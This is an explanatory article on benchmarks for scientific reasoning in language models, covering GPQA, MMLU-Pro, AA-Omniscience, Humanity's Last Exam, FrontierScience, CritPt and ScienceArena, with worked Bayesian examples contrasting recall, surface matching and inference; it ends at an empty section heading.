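# Benchmarks for scientific reasoning in language models and what each tests

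## Recall, surface matching and the inference of hidden variables

A benchmark for language models is a set of tasks with rules for marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and follow their progress. Some benchmarks for scientific reasoning consist of exam questions in physics or biology. In others, the model must find the law behind a table of measurements, or behind the results of experiments it chooses in a simulated laboratory.

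A score on a scientific reasoning benchmark is hard to interpret because a model can reach the right answer in different ways. It may recall the answer from its training text, follow a cue in the question's wording, or infer something unstated from the evidence provided, which is what most people mean by scientific reasoning. A correct answer scores the same in each case, so what a benchmark tests depends on which of these methods can solve its tasks.

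### The parts of a benchmark item

A benchmark item is a single task with an input, an expected answer and a scoring rule. The input is everything the model receives, which includes the question and may include data, a list of options or a simulator to query. The expected answer may be a letter, a number, a formula or a paragraph. The scoring rule turns the model's answer into a mark. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, in which the model's answer must be identical to the expected one. They found that 17.1% made some use of a model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's answer against a reference or rubric.

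Bean and colleagues treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together serve as a proxy for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used collection of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is exact match. This metric scores only the final answer, so a model that had memorised every answer would get full marks. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, so they had probably memorised some of the originals. Bean and colleagues read the drop as a likely sign of contamination, the presence of benchmark questions, answers or their sources in a model's training data.

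### Three routes to a right answer

Recall means reaching an answer by reproducing a fact, formula or finding learned in training. It is appropriate for a question such as the boiling point of ethanol, which tests memory. Recall is a problem when a benchmark is meant to test something else, and benchmark design often makes recall easy. Roughly two in five of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues reused material from earlier ones, which raises the chance that models have already seen it. Memory of a partial answer or of closely related information can also spoil the measurement, even if the model has never seen an exact copy of the question.

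Surface matching means reaching an answer from wording, format or resemblance to familiar text, without estimating what produced the evidence. To look for it in everyday situations, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 46 language models and 142 people short scenarios, each with two possible completions. In one, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets warmer. People and models both do well on this version. A second version changes one word, putting the soup on the table. The better completion is now "colder", but most of the familiar pattern (soup, stove, turning on) remains, and both groups do badly.

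These are not scientific problems, and stronger models made fewer mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, compared with 71% for the human participants. Both models are well behind the best of December 2026. But wrong answers to reworded items are only indirect evidence of how a model reached its answer, and Studdiford and Lupyan also examined the models' neurons. They located some that responded to the specific content of a scenario and others that responded to its abstract structure, then disturbed each kind. The content-sensitive neurons contributed most to making the models answer as people do. This explains the models' resemblance to people better than it explains their correct answers, but it suggests that surface matching is a common way for both models and people to answer such questions.

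The remaining way to answer an item is to infer from evidence. The model estimates what produced the observations in the item, then uses that estimate to reach the answer.

### Latent variables and the arithmetic of inference

A latent variable is a quantity, entity or rule that produces the observations but does not itself appear among them. Neptune was one until astronomers observed it in 1846, after Adams and Le Verrier had predicted its position from irregularities in the path of Uranus. The term "latent reasoning" uses "latent" differently, to refer to computation in a model's internal activations. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) describes it as thinking in a continuous space and verbalising only the answer.

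Write z for the latent variable, x for the observations in the item, and y for a further observation that the item may ask the model to predict. Probability theory gives a rule for learning about z from x:

p(z | x) ∝ p(z) p(x | z)

The letter p stands for probability and the upright bar for "given". The prior, p(z), expresses the model's prior knowledge as a probability for each candidate value of z before it sees the evidence in the task. The likelihood, p(x | z), is the probability of the observations if that candidate were true. The posterior, p(z | x), is the probability of each candidate after the evidence. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get the posterior, one multiplies prior by likelihood for every candidate and rescales the products to add up to 1.

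Prediction takes a second step:

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | z) p(z | x) dz

The left side is the predictive distribution, the probability of each possible new observation y given the old observations x. On the right, p(y | z) is the prediction under a particular candidate z, and the posterior p(z | x) is the weight given to that prediction. The integral adds up the weighted predictions over all values of z. If there are only two candidates, it becomes a sum of two terms. The formula holds when x provides no further information about y once z is fixed. A model can infer the posterior adequately and still predict y poorly. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found this in *BayesBench* with seven older open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

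### Two force laws

Suppose that two bodies attract each other with a force F that depends on the distance r between them, in units where F = 1 at r = 1. The latent variable z is the law, which is either the inverse-square law, F = 1/r², or the 1.5-power law, F = 1/r^1.5. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) uses the 1.5-power law as an altered version of Newtonian gravitation. Schools teach the inverse-square law, so let its prior probability be 0.99 and that of the 1.5-power law 0.01.

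At r = 1 the inverse-square law and the 1.5-power law both give a force of 1, so a measurement there cannot distinguish them. At r = 4 the inverse-square law gives 1/16, or 0.0625, and the 1.5-power law gives 1/8, or 0.125. An instrument at r = 4 reads 0.12. Its errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.03, so the likelihood of a reading x is proportional to exp(−(x − F)² / (2 × 0.03²)), where F is the force the law predicts. The reading differs from the 1.5-power value by 0.005, a sixth of a standard deviation, which gives a likelihood factor of 0.986. It differs from the inverse-square value by 0.0575, nearly two standard deviations, which gives a factor of 0.159. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 6.2 to 1 in favour of the 1.5-power law.

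The reading is about six times as likely under the 1.5-power law as under the inverse-square law, but this isn't enough to overcome the prior. Prior times likelihood is 0.01 × 0.986 = 0.0099 for the 1.5-power law and 0.99 × 0.159 = 0.158 for the inverse-square law. After rescaling, the 1.5-power law has a probability of about 6%. A surprising reading from a slightly unreliable instrument is still more likely to be an error than a new law of nature. But the likelihoods of independent readings multiply, so if the instrument keeps returning 0.12, the 1.5-power law soon becomes the more probable one.

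| Readings of 0.12 at r = 4 | Probability of the 1.5-power law | Average predicted force at r = 4 | Force from the recited inverse-square law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.063 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 6% | 0.066 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.080 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 71% | 0.107 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.121 | 0.0625 |

The third column is the mean of the predictive distribution, and the last column is the answer of a model that applies the memorized inverse-square law regardless of its input. After four readings, that model's answer is wrong by a factor of about two, and a test item on the force at r = 4 will reveal the error.

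Many items cannot distinguish a model that recites the familiar law from one that infers the law from data. The two laws agree at r = 1, and between r = 0.95 and r = 1.05 they never differ by more than the error of a single reading. A question about r = 16 also fails if the model's answer only has to agree with a measurement, because the forces there, 0.004 and 0.016, are both too small to detect above the noise. Asking whether the force weakens with distance fails too, since it does under both laws. And if a benchmark's hidden laws were drawn at the prior odds, the reciting model would name the right law 99 times in 100 without looking at any data. Bean and colleagues give a real example of the same problem. Exams taken without a calculator use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built from them reveals little about how models handle larger numbers.

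A wrong law can therefore predict well over a convenient range. In *Can LLMs Understand What They Predict?*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that accurate prediction often does not require recovering the mechanism behind the observations. For this reason, benchmark authors score predictive fit and structural recovery separately. Predictive fit is how closely a submitted law or model predicts observations it was not given. Structural recovery is whether the submitted law has the same form as the hidden one.

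With only one reading, the item can reward careless reasoning. A model that weighs the evidence correctly still answers "inverse-square", as does the model that recites the law. A model that ignores the prior and picks the nearest curve answers "1.5-power". If the hidden law is the 1.5-power law, the scoring rule passes the careless model and fails the careful one. Supplying more readings would fix this, as would stating that the two laws are equally likely. With even prior odds, one reading of 0.12 gives the 1.5-power law a probability of 86%. Another fix is to let the model choose the distance. At r = 0.5 the laws give forces of 4 and 2.83, so a single measurement with the same instrument would settle the question.

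### Forward and inverse questions

In a forward question, the model is given a cause or law and has to work out its consequence. In an inverse question, it is given observations and has to infer the hidden cause or law. An example of a forward question is "A force is 1 at r = 1 and falls off as 1/r^1.5. What is it at r = 4?" The answer, 0.125, takes a line of arithmetic. An inverse question about the same situation is "A force is 1 at r = 1, and four readings at r = 4 all give 0.12. Is the law 1/r² or 1/r^1.5?"

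Newton faced a real version of this problem. *Framework Confirmation by Newtonian Abduction* (2018) describes his precession theorem for nearly circular orbits. If the point of closest approach stays in the same place on every revolution, the force is exactly inverse-square. If the point drifts, the rate of drift measures how far the exponent departs from 2. The exponent can't be observed directly, but it can be inferred from the drift recorded in astronomical tables. Under the 1.5-power law, the drift would be hard to miss, because a planet would return to its closest point after about 294° of travel instead of 360°.

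Small changes in wording can turn an inverse question into a forward one, or the reverse. If an item gives the readings above and asks for the force at r = 9 without stating the law, the answer is about 0.037 or 0.012, depending on which law holds. The model has to infer the law to make the prediction, so the item contains an inverse question. Adding the words "the force obeys an inverse-square law" leaves a forward question, with some odd readings to ignore. Even calling the bodies "planets" partly removes the need for inference, because it can prompt the model to recall the law that planets are known to follow.

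In inverse questions, unlike most forward questions, several causes may also fit the same observations. The rule F = 2^(1−r), under which force halves with every added unit of distance, matches the 1.5-power law at both r = 1 (F = 1) and r = 4 (F = 0.125), so no number of readings at those two distances could distinguish them. The worked example avoids this problem only because its prior allowed just two candidates. If an item requires the solver to find "the law" without a list of candidates, it has to supply readings at other distances, such as r = 2, where the power law gives 0.354 and the halving rule gives 0.5. Otherwise, its expected answer is just one of many defensible ones.

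Inverse questions are not necessarily harder either. Studdiford and Lupyan asked about everyday scenarios in both directions. In one inverse question, Ali pushes on a wagon, the wagon moves, and the task is to infer where Ali was in relation to it. People and models were highly accurate. When the scenario placed Ali inside the wagon and asked what the wagon did, both were systematically wrong. With only two options, the inverse version may just require rejecting an implausible one. Similarly, if a benchmark lists the inverse-square and 1.5-power laws as options A and B, the model has less to discover.

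### When the same item tests different things

Whether an item requires inference about a latent variable depends on both the item and what the model has already learned. The formula represents that learning as the model's prior, p(z). A model that had never encountered the inverse-square law would have no reason to start at odds of 99 to 1. A model trained on the benchmark's own list of altered laws might give the 1.5-power law without using the readings. The same item tests inference in the first model and recall in the second.

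Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* Their benchmark has 118 problems from published research, each with data and at least one published formula. In a separate audit, they gave fourteen models only the variables' names, units, descriptions and typical ranges, without the data, and asked each to write the standard formula from memory five times. A model counted as recalling the formula if at least three of its five attempts had the same structure as the best published one. All fourteen models recalled the formula for 11 of the problems, none did for 46, and only some did for the other 61, just over half. So for most of these problems, whether a correct formula could have come from memory has to be checked separately for each model.

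Recall rates ranged from 15.3% of problems for GPT-4o-mini to 44.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6, the best of the fourteen models at recovering hidden laws, recalled 33.9%, slightly less than its predecessor GPT-5.5. The same audit found that GPT-6 recalled 76.0% of AI Feynman, an older benchmark of textbook equations, so a model that scores well on that benchmark may have inferred very little.

The audit can show that a model is able to produce a formula without data, but not that it relied on memory when it had the data. A model that fails three times out of five may also remember enough of the formula for the data to help it recall the rest. Huang and colleagues say that a recalled formula may be indistinguishable from an inferred one, and the submitted answer alone doesn't reveal which it is. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) controls prior knowledge instead of measuring it.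 It varies how much of that knowledge it supplies with a physics problem, so the same hidden law can be more or less familiar to the same model.

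## Question-and-answer tests of scientific knowledge

The most widely quoted science scores come from question-and-answer tests. The model receives a question, sometimes with a picture or a list of options, and returns a letter or a short phrase. It has no instrument readings to interpret or experiments to run. These tests are easy to mark, but the obvious way to answer correctly is by recall, and some of the tests are meant to measure only that. Benchmark designers have mostly tried to make the answers hard to look up or guess.

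### GPQA and its Diamond subset

GPQA ("Google-Proof Q&A") is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues released in 2023. "Google-proof" means that an intelligent person from outside the field should still get the questions wrong, even with a search engine. Rein's team checked this for each question.

First, an expert who has or is pursuing a PhD in the field writes a question, its options and an explanation of the answer. A second expert from the same field answers the question and comments on it, and the writer may then revise the question. A third expert answers the revised version. Then three skilled non-experts try to answer it. They have the same level of training but in other fields, so a chemist might get a physics question. They can search the web freely but can't use a language model, and they spent over half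 an hour per question on average.

Rein's team used the results to select two smaller sets from the pool. The main set leaves out questions that both experts missed or that all three non-experts got right. The Diamond set keeps only questions that both experts answered correctly and at most one non-expert did. An expert's wrong answer doesn't disqualify a question if the expert then clearly identified the mistake, which is why expert accuracy on Diamond is below 100%.

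| Set | Questions | Expert accuracy (approx.) | Skilled non-expert accuracy (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions collected | 546 | 65% | 34% |
| Main set | 448 | 72% | 30% |
| Diamond | 198 | 81% | 22% |

Experts answered 65% of the full pool of questions correctly, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. The survey *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) describes the 74% as an estimate of the questions' objectivity. By that estimate, about a quarter of the questions lack an answer that other experts would confirm.

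The Diamond accuracy figures partly reflect how the questions were selected, because the same answers were used to choose the questions and to calculate accuracy. If three non-experts guessed blindly on every question, each would be right a quarter of the time overall, but only a sixth of the time on the questions that at most one of them got right. So the non-experts' 22% doesn't show that the questions mislead outsiders, even though it is below the 25% expected from blind guessing. A fresh group of non-experts would probably score a little higher on Diamond, and a fresh group of experts a little lower.

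### MMLU-Pro

By 2024 most leading models scored 86% to 87% on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with 57 subjects, so it hardly distinguished between them. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) rebuilt it as *MMLU-Pro*. They ran eight small models on the old questions and removed the 5,886 that more than four models answered correctly. They added university-level science problems from a website and two existing collections, then had GPT-4-Turbo write extra wrong options to raise the number of options per question from four to as many as ten. The new benchmark has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, including law and history. About 83% of the questions have ten options, and the average is 9.47.

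Adding more options to a question increases the chance that one marked wrong is actually correct. In the questions inherited from MMLU, reviewers found 1,953 options marked wrong that were correct, along with 350 wrong reference answers. The website problems contained another 483 wrong reference answers. Wang and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to flag suspicious options and human experts to remove them.

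The new questions require more step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o, the best model of mid-2024, scored 72.6% when it wrote out its reasoning, about 19 points more than when it answered directly. Writing out the reasoning brought no such gain on the original MMLU. Wang and colleagues also examined 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes and attributed 39% to flawed reasoning, 35% to missing specialist knowledge and 12% to arithmetic. A model therefore needs both knowledge and reasoning to do well, and its overall score does not measure them separately.

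### What a guess is worth

If a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and can only guess blindly at the other 40, its score depends heavily on the answer format. The table treats every blind guess at an open question as wrong.

| Format | What the model does with the 40 | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Four options | guesses | 70 |
| Ten options | guesses | 64 |
| Open answer, no penalty | guesses | 60 |
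| Open answer, one point off for each error | guesses | 20 |
| Open answer, one point off for each error | abstains | 60 |

Correction for chance recovers the 60 from a multiple-choice score. If s is the share of right answers and k is the number of options, the estimated share of questions that the model knows is

(s − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Correcting for guessing lowers a raw score of 70% to 60% on a test with four options per question, but only to 67% with ten. On GPQA's full pool of questions, the correction lowers the experts' score from 65% to 53% and the non-experts' from 34% to 12%, so half an hour of web searching per question helped the non-experts very little.

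Some examiners apply the same correction by deducting 1/(k − 1) of a point for each wrong answer. On a four-option test, the deduction is a third of a point, and a blind guess gains nothing on average. With a larger penalty, blind guessing lowers the average score. If a wrong answer loses λ points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 25% for a penalty of a third of a point and 50% for a penalty of one point.

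The correction treats every question as either known or a blind guess. But a model that doesn't know the answer may still be able to rule out two of the four options as absurd. If the model in the table could do this for all 40 of its unknown questions, it would score 80, and the corrected estimate of the number it knows would be 73.

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, measured how much models gain by eliminating weak options. They grouped five GPQA questions on one topic, shuffled all 20 options into a single list, and asked the model to assign an answer to each question. A model that knows an answer should still find it in the longer list, unless an option from another question also fits. Elimination is harder because the list also contains the correct answers to the other four questions.

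Every model scored lower with the longer list of answers. All were run with reasoning switched off or set to its minimum. On GPQA, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 88.7% to 81.2% and gpt-oss-120b from 65.5% to 50.8%. Part of the drop comes from fewer lucky guesses, since a random guess is right one time in 20 instead of one in four. Correcting both formats for chance leaves a gap of about 5 points for Gemini and 6 for gpt-oss-120b, which is a fairer estimate of how much elimination had raised their scores. The longer prompt doesn't seem to have caused the drop. In a control test on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Eltahir and colleagues filled the list with answers to unrelated questions, and none of the text models scored below its ordinary multiple-choice result.

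They also removed the right answer from some questions and allowed the model to reply "none". Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose one of the remaining options on 38% of the GPQA questions changed this way. Ordinary multiple-choice scores don't measure this error, because the options always include a right answer.

### AA-Omniscience and the cost of a wrong answer

The habit is easy to see when a test has open answers and penalizes wrong ones. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is such a test, published by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares language models. An automated agent drew its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in six domains, one of which is science, engineering and mathematics. The model being tested gets no tools and is told to answer only if it is confident. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal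 place. A model judge marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect, and it counts an admission of ignorance as no attempt.

Let c, p, i and a be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. Jackson and colleagues report three figures:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

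The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, so an accurate model can still have a high rate. In the November 2025 results, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting tied with Grok 4 for the best accuracy, 39%, but it answered wrongly in 81% of the remaining cases, which is 49 of every 100 questions overall.

| Model (November 2025) | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Omniscience Index |
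|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | about −10 |

The approximate entries are calculated from the published figures and the definitions. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered less than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but ranked higher because it declined to answer more often. However, Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of the 36 tested.

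Artificial Analysis has since cut the set to 3,000 questions, dropping those that had become too easy. Its overall index of model ability now counts accuracy and hallucination separately, with weights of 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. On the November 2025 figures, a model that never answered would still score slightly higher than GPT-5, with 5 of the 15 available points compared with 4.85.

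AA-Omniscience tests recall, not inference. It also measures how well a model can distinguish what it recalls from what it is making up, which may matter as much as recall to a scientist looking up a constant.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE, is a much harder set of 2,500 questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. According to Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, was inspired by a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought tests like MMLU were too easy. Roughly a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short exact answer. About 14% include an image.

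Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected the questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* from specialists around the world, offering a prize pool of $500,000. They first tested each submission on several leading models. A question with an exact answer advanced only if every model failed, while a multiple-choice question could advance if one model answered correctly, since it might have guessed. Around 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this screening, and human reviewers chose the final set from these.

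GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 all scored below 10% on HLE at its launch in early 2025, partly because they were among the models used to reject easy questions. Their overconfidence was more telling than their scores. Models must give a confidence figure with every HLE answer, and a well-calibrated model is right on about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. The early models had calibration errors above 70 percentage points because they were nearly always confident, even though nearly all their answers were wrong.

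### Wrong answers in the answer key

The model filter can raise the share of questions with wrong reference answers. It keeps questions where the models' answers differ from the reference answer, which also happens when the reference answer is wrong. Suppose 5 in every 100 attempted submissions to HLE had a wrong reference answer, and no model happened to give that same answer. All 5 would pass the filter. Only about 19 in 100 attempts passed in total, so the faulty questions would make up more than a quarter of those that passed, and the human reviewers would have to catch them. But Phan and colleagues did not require reviewers to verify a full explanation if that would take longer than five minutes.

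FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, noticed errors when it tried its agent on Humanity's Last Exam, so it audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions using AI analysis and human experts. It estimated that 29% of them, give or take 3.7 points, had reference answers that directly conflicted with published research. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the reference answer is oganesson. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, each of which decayed in about a millisecond, and theory predicts that the element would be a solid. FutureHouse blamed the errors on the incentive to stump the models. It also released a smaller set of vetted questions, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

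The maintainers later added their own check to the HLE paper. Their experts disagreed with 15.4% of the reference answers overall, and with 18% in biology, chemistry and health. With only one reviewer per question, disagreement in those three subjects rose to 25%, close to what FutureHouse had found. Part of the dispute is therefore about how many experts should review each question, since a single expert can also be wrong. The maintainers also started HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep revising.

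Even by the lower estimate, 15.4% of the answers are wrong, so a model with perfect knowledge would score about 85%. A model at 58% would then have about 27 points left to gain instead of 42. Gains above 85% would be suspect, because a model could make them only by matching incorrect answers in the key.

### Scores and replacements in late 2026

Models have little room left to improve their scores on GPQA and MMLU-Pro. In tests that Eltahir and colleagues published in September 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 88.7% on GPQA and 89.8% on MMLU-Pro in the ordinary format, with its reasoning mode off. Its GPQA score is well above the 65% that GPQA's experts scored on the full pool of questions. Scale Labs, which hosts the HLE leaderboard, no longer considers results on MMLU and GPQA strong signals of progress.

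HLE scores have climbed too, especially for agents that can search or run code. On Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, several models released between April and July 2026 are within two points of each other: Claude Opus 4.8 at 57.9%, Claude Sonnet 5 at 57.4%, GPT-5.5 Pro at 57.2% and Kimi K3 at 56.0%. The test's answer key is so uncertain that these differences mean little. All of these models are older than the strongest models of December 2026.

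In November 2025, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index still included GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and HLE. Version 5.0, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, lists all three as legacy evaluations. It replaces HLE with HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions that HLE's makers cleaned and refined with help from research communities. Half are "reasoning" questions and half are "knowledge" questions, and Artificial Analysis publishes a score for each half.

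In its account, the firm attributes the even split to the benchmark's makers but gives no criterion for it. A model that remembers the answer to a "reasoning" question can answer it by recall, so without a stated criterion, the reasoning score can't be read as a measure of how much the model worked out for itself. The makers also chose to make the halves equal, so the split doesn't show how much of the original exam was reasoning.

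Scores on the original exam and HLE-Diamond aren't comparable. For the original, Artificial Analysis used only the 2,158 text-only questions, to be fair to models that can't read images. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, 272 of them with images. A text-only model gets those 272 without the images but is still marked on them, so it can lose up to 27 percentage points.

### What a high score supports

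Phan and colleagues say that high accuracy on their exam would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself show that a model can do research. The same is true of GPQA and the science portion of MMLU-Pro.

Answering expert-level questions of this kind can take several steps. For example, a question might ask how likely it is that a planet orbiting a Sun-like star every 0.125 years passes across the face of the star as seen from Earth. The solver uses Kepler's third law to find the size of the orbit, which is 0.25 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, then divides the star's radius by that distance to get a probability of about 1.9%. A model could know both rules and still fail to combine them. But this is a forward question, since the solver knows the laws and the question supplies exact values for everything else.

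A few exam questions do require inferring a latent variable from evidence. Chemistry students, for example, learn to infer a molecule's structure from its spectra. A simple question gives the formula C₂H₆O and a proton NMR spectrum with a single peak, and asks whether the compound is ethanol or dimethyl ether. It is dimethyl ether, because all six of its hydrogen atoms have identical surroundings. Even here, the evidence is clean and the candidates are few. The single peak rules out ethanol, so solvers don't have to weigh a doubtful reading against a strong prior, as they would in the example of the two force laws.

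GPQA's web test shows that people from other fields couldn't find the answers in half an hour or so, but a model could still answer from recall. Unlike a chemist searching the web for the answer to a physics question, it may have read the relevant specialist literature during training. High scores are therefore good evidence that a model has a great deal of specialist knowledge and can apply it in several steps, provided that it didn't learn the answers through contamination of its training data or infer them from the wording of the options.

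Artificial Analysis appears to make a similar distinction. Its index lists HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience under "General". The "Science" category consists of Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research workflows a model carries out on a computer, and the harder part of CritPt, a collection of physics problems. A model could score 100% on GPQA without ever having to decide, as an astronomer looking for planets does, whether a faint dip in months of noisy brightness readings is a planet, a starspot or a fault in the detector.

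## Expert problems and the interpretation of laboratory data

Some benchmarks contain problems that take a specialist hours instead of minutes. Most of these problems are still forward questions, and they are difficult because they take many steps. Others give the model laboratory measurements, such as a list of spectral peaks or a photograph of a gel, and require it to work out what produced them.

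### FrontierScience

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) published 100 questions from the olympiad part of OpenAI's *FrontierScience* and 60 from the research part, chosen from a pool of more than 700. They kept the rest private to help detect contamination of the public set.

Former olympiad medallists and national team coaches wrote the olympiad questions, each with a short answer. One question places two masses, M₁ and M₂, a distance R apart in a frame that rotates with them. It asks where a third, tiny mass could stay at rest on the far side of M₁. Let α be M₂'s share of the total mass, and let d be the tiny mass's distance from the centre of mass. In units where R, the total mass and the gravitational constant are all 1, gravity balances the centrifugal force when

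(1 − α)/(d − α)² + α/(d + 1 − α)² = d

Setting d = 1 + ε and keeping only first-order terms gives ε = 5α/12, so the expected answer is x = −R(1 + 5α/12). Although the question is new, this position is the third Lagrange point, and the same approximation appears in textbooks. A model that recognises the set-up can therefore skip the derivation.

A few of the olympiad questions are inverse problems, in which the solver has to infer a cause from its effects. In a biology example, cells treated with a drug that blocks the enzyme topoisomerase I make a shorter RNA product than the gene's sequence predicts. Adding a second drug, trichostatin A, mostly restores the full length. The solver has to identify what changed, which is the speed at which RNA polymerase moves along the DNA. The gels don't show that speed, but a solver who remembers that it affects splicing may be able to answer without them.

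The research questions are meant to take at least three to five hours. GPT-5 grades each answer against the question's 10-point rubric, which gives some points for intermediate steps, and an answer needs 7 points to pass. This threshold discards information, since a model that earned 6 points on every question would score 0%, while one that earned 7 on a quarter of them and nothing on the rest would score 25%.

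Rubric points can also reward recall. One question asks how chemists can modify the nitrogen bridges of nickel phthalocyanine, a large ring-shaped molecule, and how the changes affect its properties. The rubric gives a point for correctly describing a process that uses thiolates, a class of sulfur compounds. The question doesn't mention thiolates or give data that point to them, so the solver has to know the chemistry already.

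GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research questions, compared with 92% on GPQA. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on the olympiad questions, and GPT-5 tied with GPT-5.2 on the research questions. Because there are 60 research questions, a score of 25% has a margin of error of about 11 points. Wang and colleagues discarded or rewrote questions that OpenAI's internal models answered well, so they expect the results to understate those models' performance relative to competitors. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how well the best models of December 2026 would do.

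### CritPt

*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, September 2025) introduced CritPt, a set of physics research problems whose answers a program can check without a model judge. More than 50 physicists wrote the problems from their own unpublished work, which makes it hard for a model to recall an answer. Each challenge resembles a first research project for a new PhD student.

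The challenges break down into smaller tasks called checkpoints, which help locate where a model fails. The research group Epoch AI counts 71 challenges and roughly 190 checkpoints. A 2026 talk to the American Physical Society, *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, listed 75 and 200. Scores on full challenges can be much lower than scores on their parts. A model that got each step right half the time would complete a three-step challenge one time in eight.

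The Decoder reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the first independent results, from late 2025, with 9.1%. Artificial Analysis runs 70 of the problems on the original version, so that score means about six correct answers. It gives the models no agent harness, the software that would let them run code or use other tools, and sends their answers to a grading server run by the benchmark's makers.

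The makers have since released a revised dataset, CritPt v2, and the hard subset in the Artificial Analysis index comes from it. The 9.1% score can't be compared with scores on that subset because the problems differ. That score is also a year old, and a hard subset is most useful when the strongest models can solve many of the other problems.

### ScienceArena

*ScienceArena* uses real exams from thirteen olympiad competitions in physics, chemistry and biology. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) converted the exams into text and images, and olympiad medallists checked the result. The benchmark uses the official marking schemes, which give partial credit for a correct set-up even when the final value is wrong.

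Language models grade the physics and chemistry answers. To test these judges, Zhao and colleagues had gold medallists grade five older models' answers to two 2025 exams. Two Gemini judges came within one point of the medallists' total for every model on both exams. The researchers then tested fourteen models released between December 2025 and May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average score, and the table compares its scores with human scores on the theory papers.

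| Exam | Gold medal threshold | Best human | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, IPhO 2025 (out of 30) | 23.4 | 29.2 | 29.45 |
| Chemistry, IChO 2025 (out of 60) | 36.6 | 57.1 | 48.95 |
| Biology, IBO 2023 (out of 453) | 354.7 | 395.4 | 431 |

A Gemini judge might favour Gemini models, but that can't explain their whole lead, because Gemini models took the top three places on the biology exam, which has an answer key and needs no judge.

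Contamination is harder to rule out because all fourteen models came out after the exams in the table. Zhao and colleagues identify only one case in which a model's release clearly preceded the exams. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in June 2025, a few weeks before that year's physics and chemistry papers, and scored just above the gold threshold on both. GPT-5.5 scored 29.75 out of 30 on the July 2026 physics exam, three months after its release. That looks like strong evidence against recall, but Zhao and colleagues don't count it as a clean test because they couldn't confirm exactly which version they had reached through the provider's service.

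Long problems are difficult partly because a solver has to keep track of everything. When Zhao and colleagues gave four models the sub-questions one at a time instead of all at once, scores rose in all 16 comparisons. On one chemistry exam, Claude Opus 4.7 gained more than 10 points out of 60.

Some of the remaining errors seem to come from matching a question's surface features to a familiar pattern. In one chemistry question, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to draw the product of an Evans aldol reaction, a standard way to join two molecules with a controlled three-dimensional arrangement. It fluently described a typical aldol reaction but put the groups in the wrong places for these molecules. It scored 0 out of 15 for the arrangement and 0 out of 4 for the product. Across all models, answers earned 34.7% of the available points on questions about such three-dimensional arrangements, compared with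 78.4% on physical chemistry.

### The Scientific Discovery Evaluation

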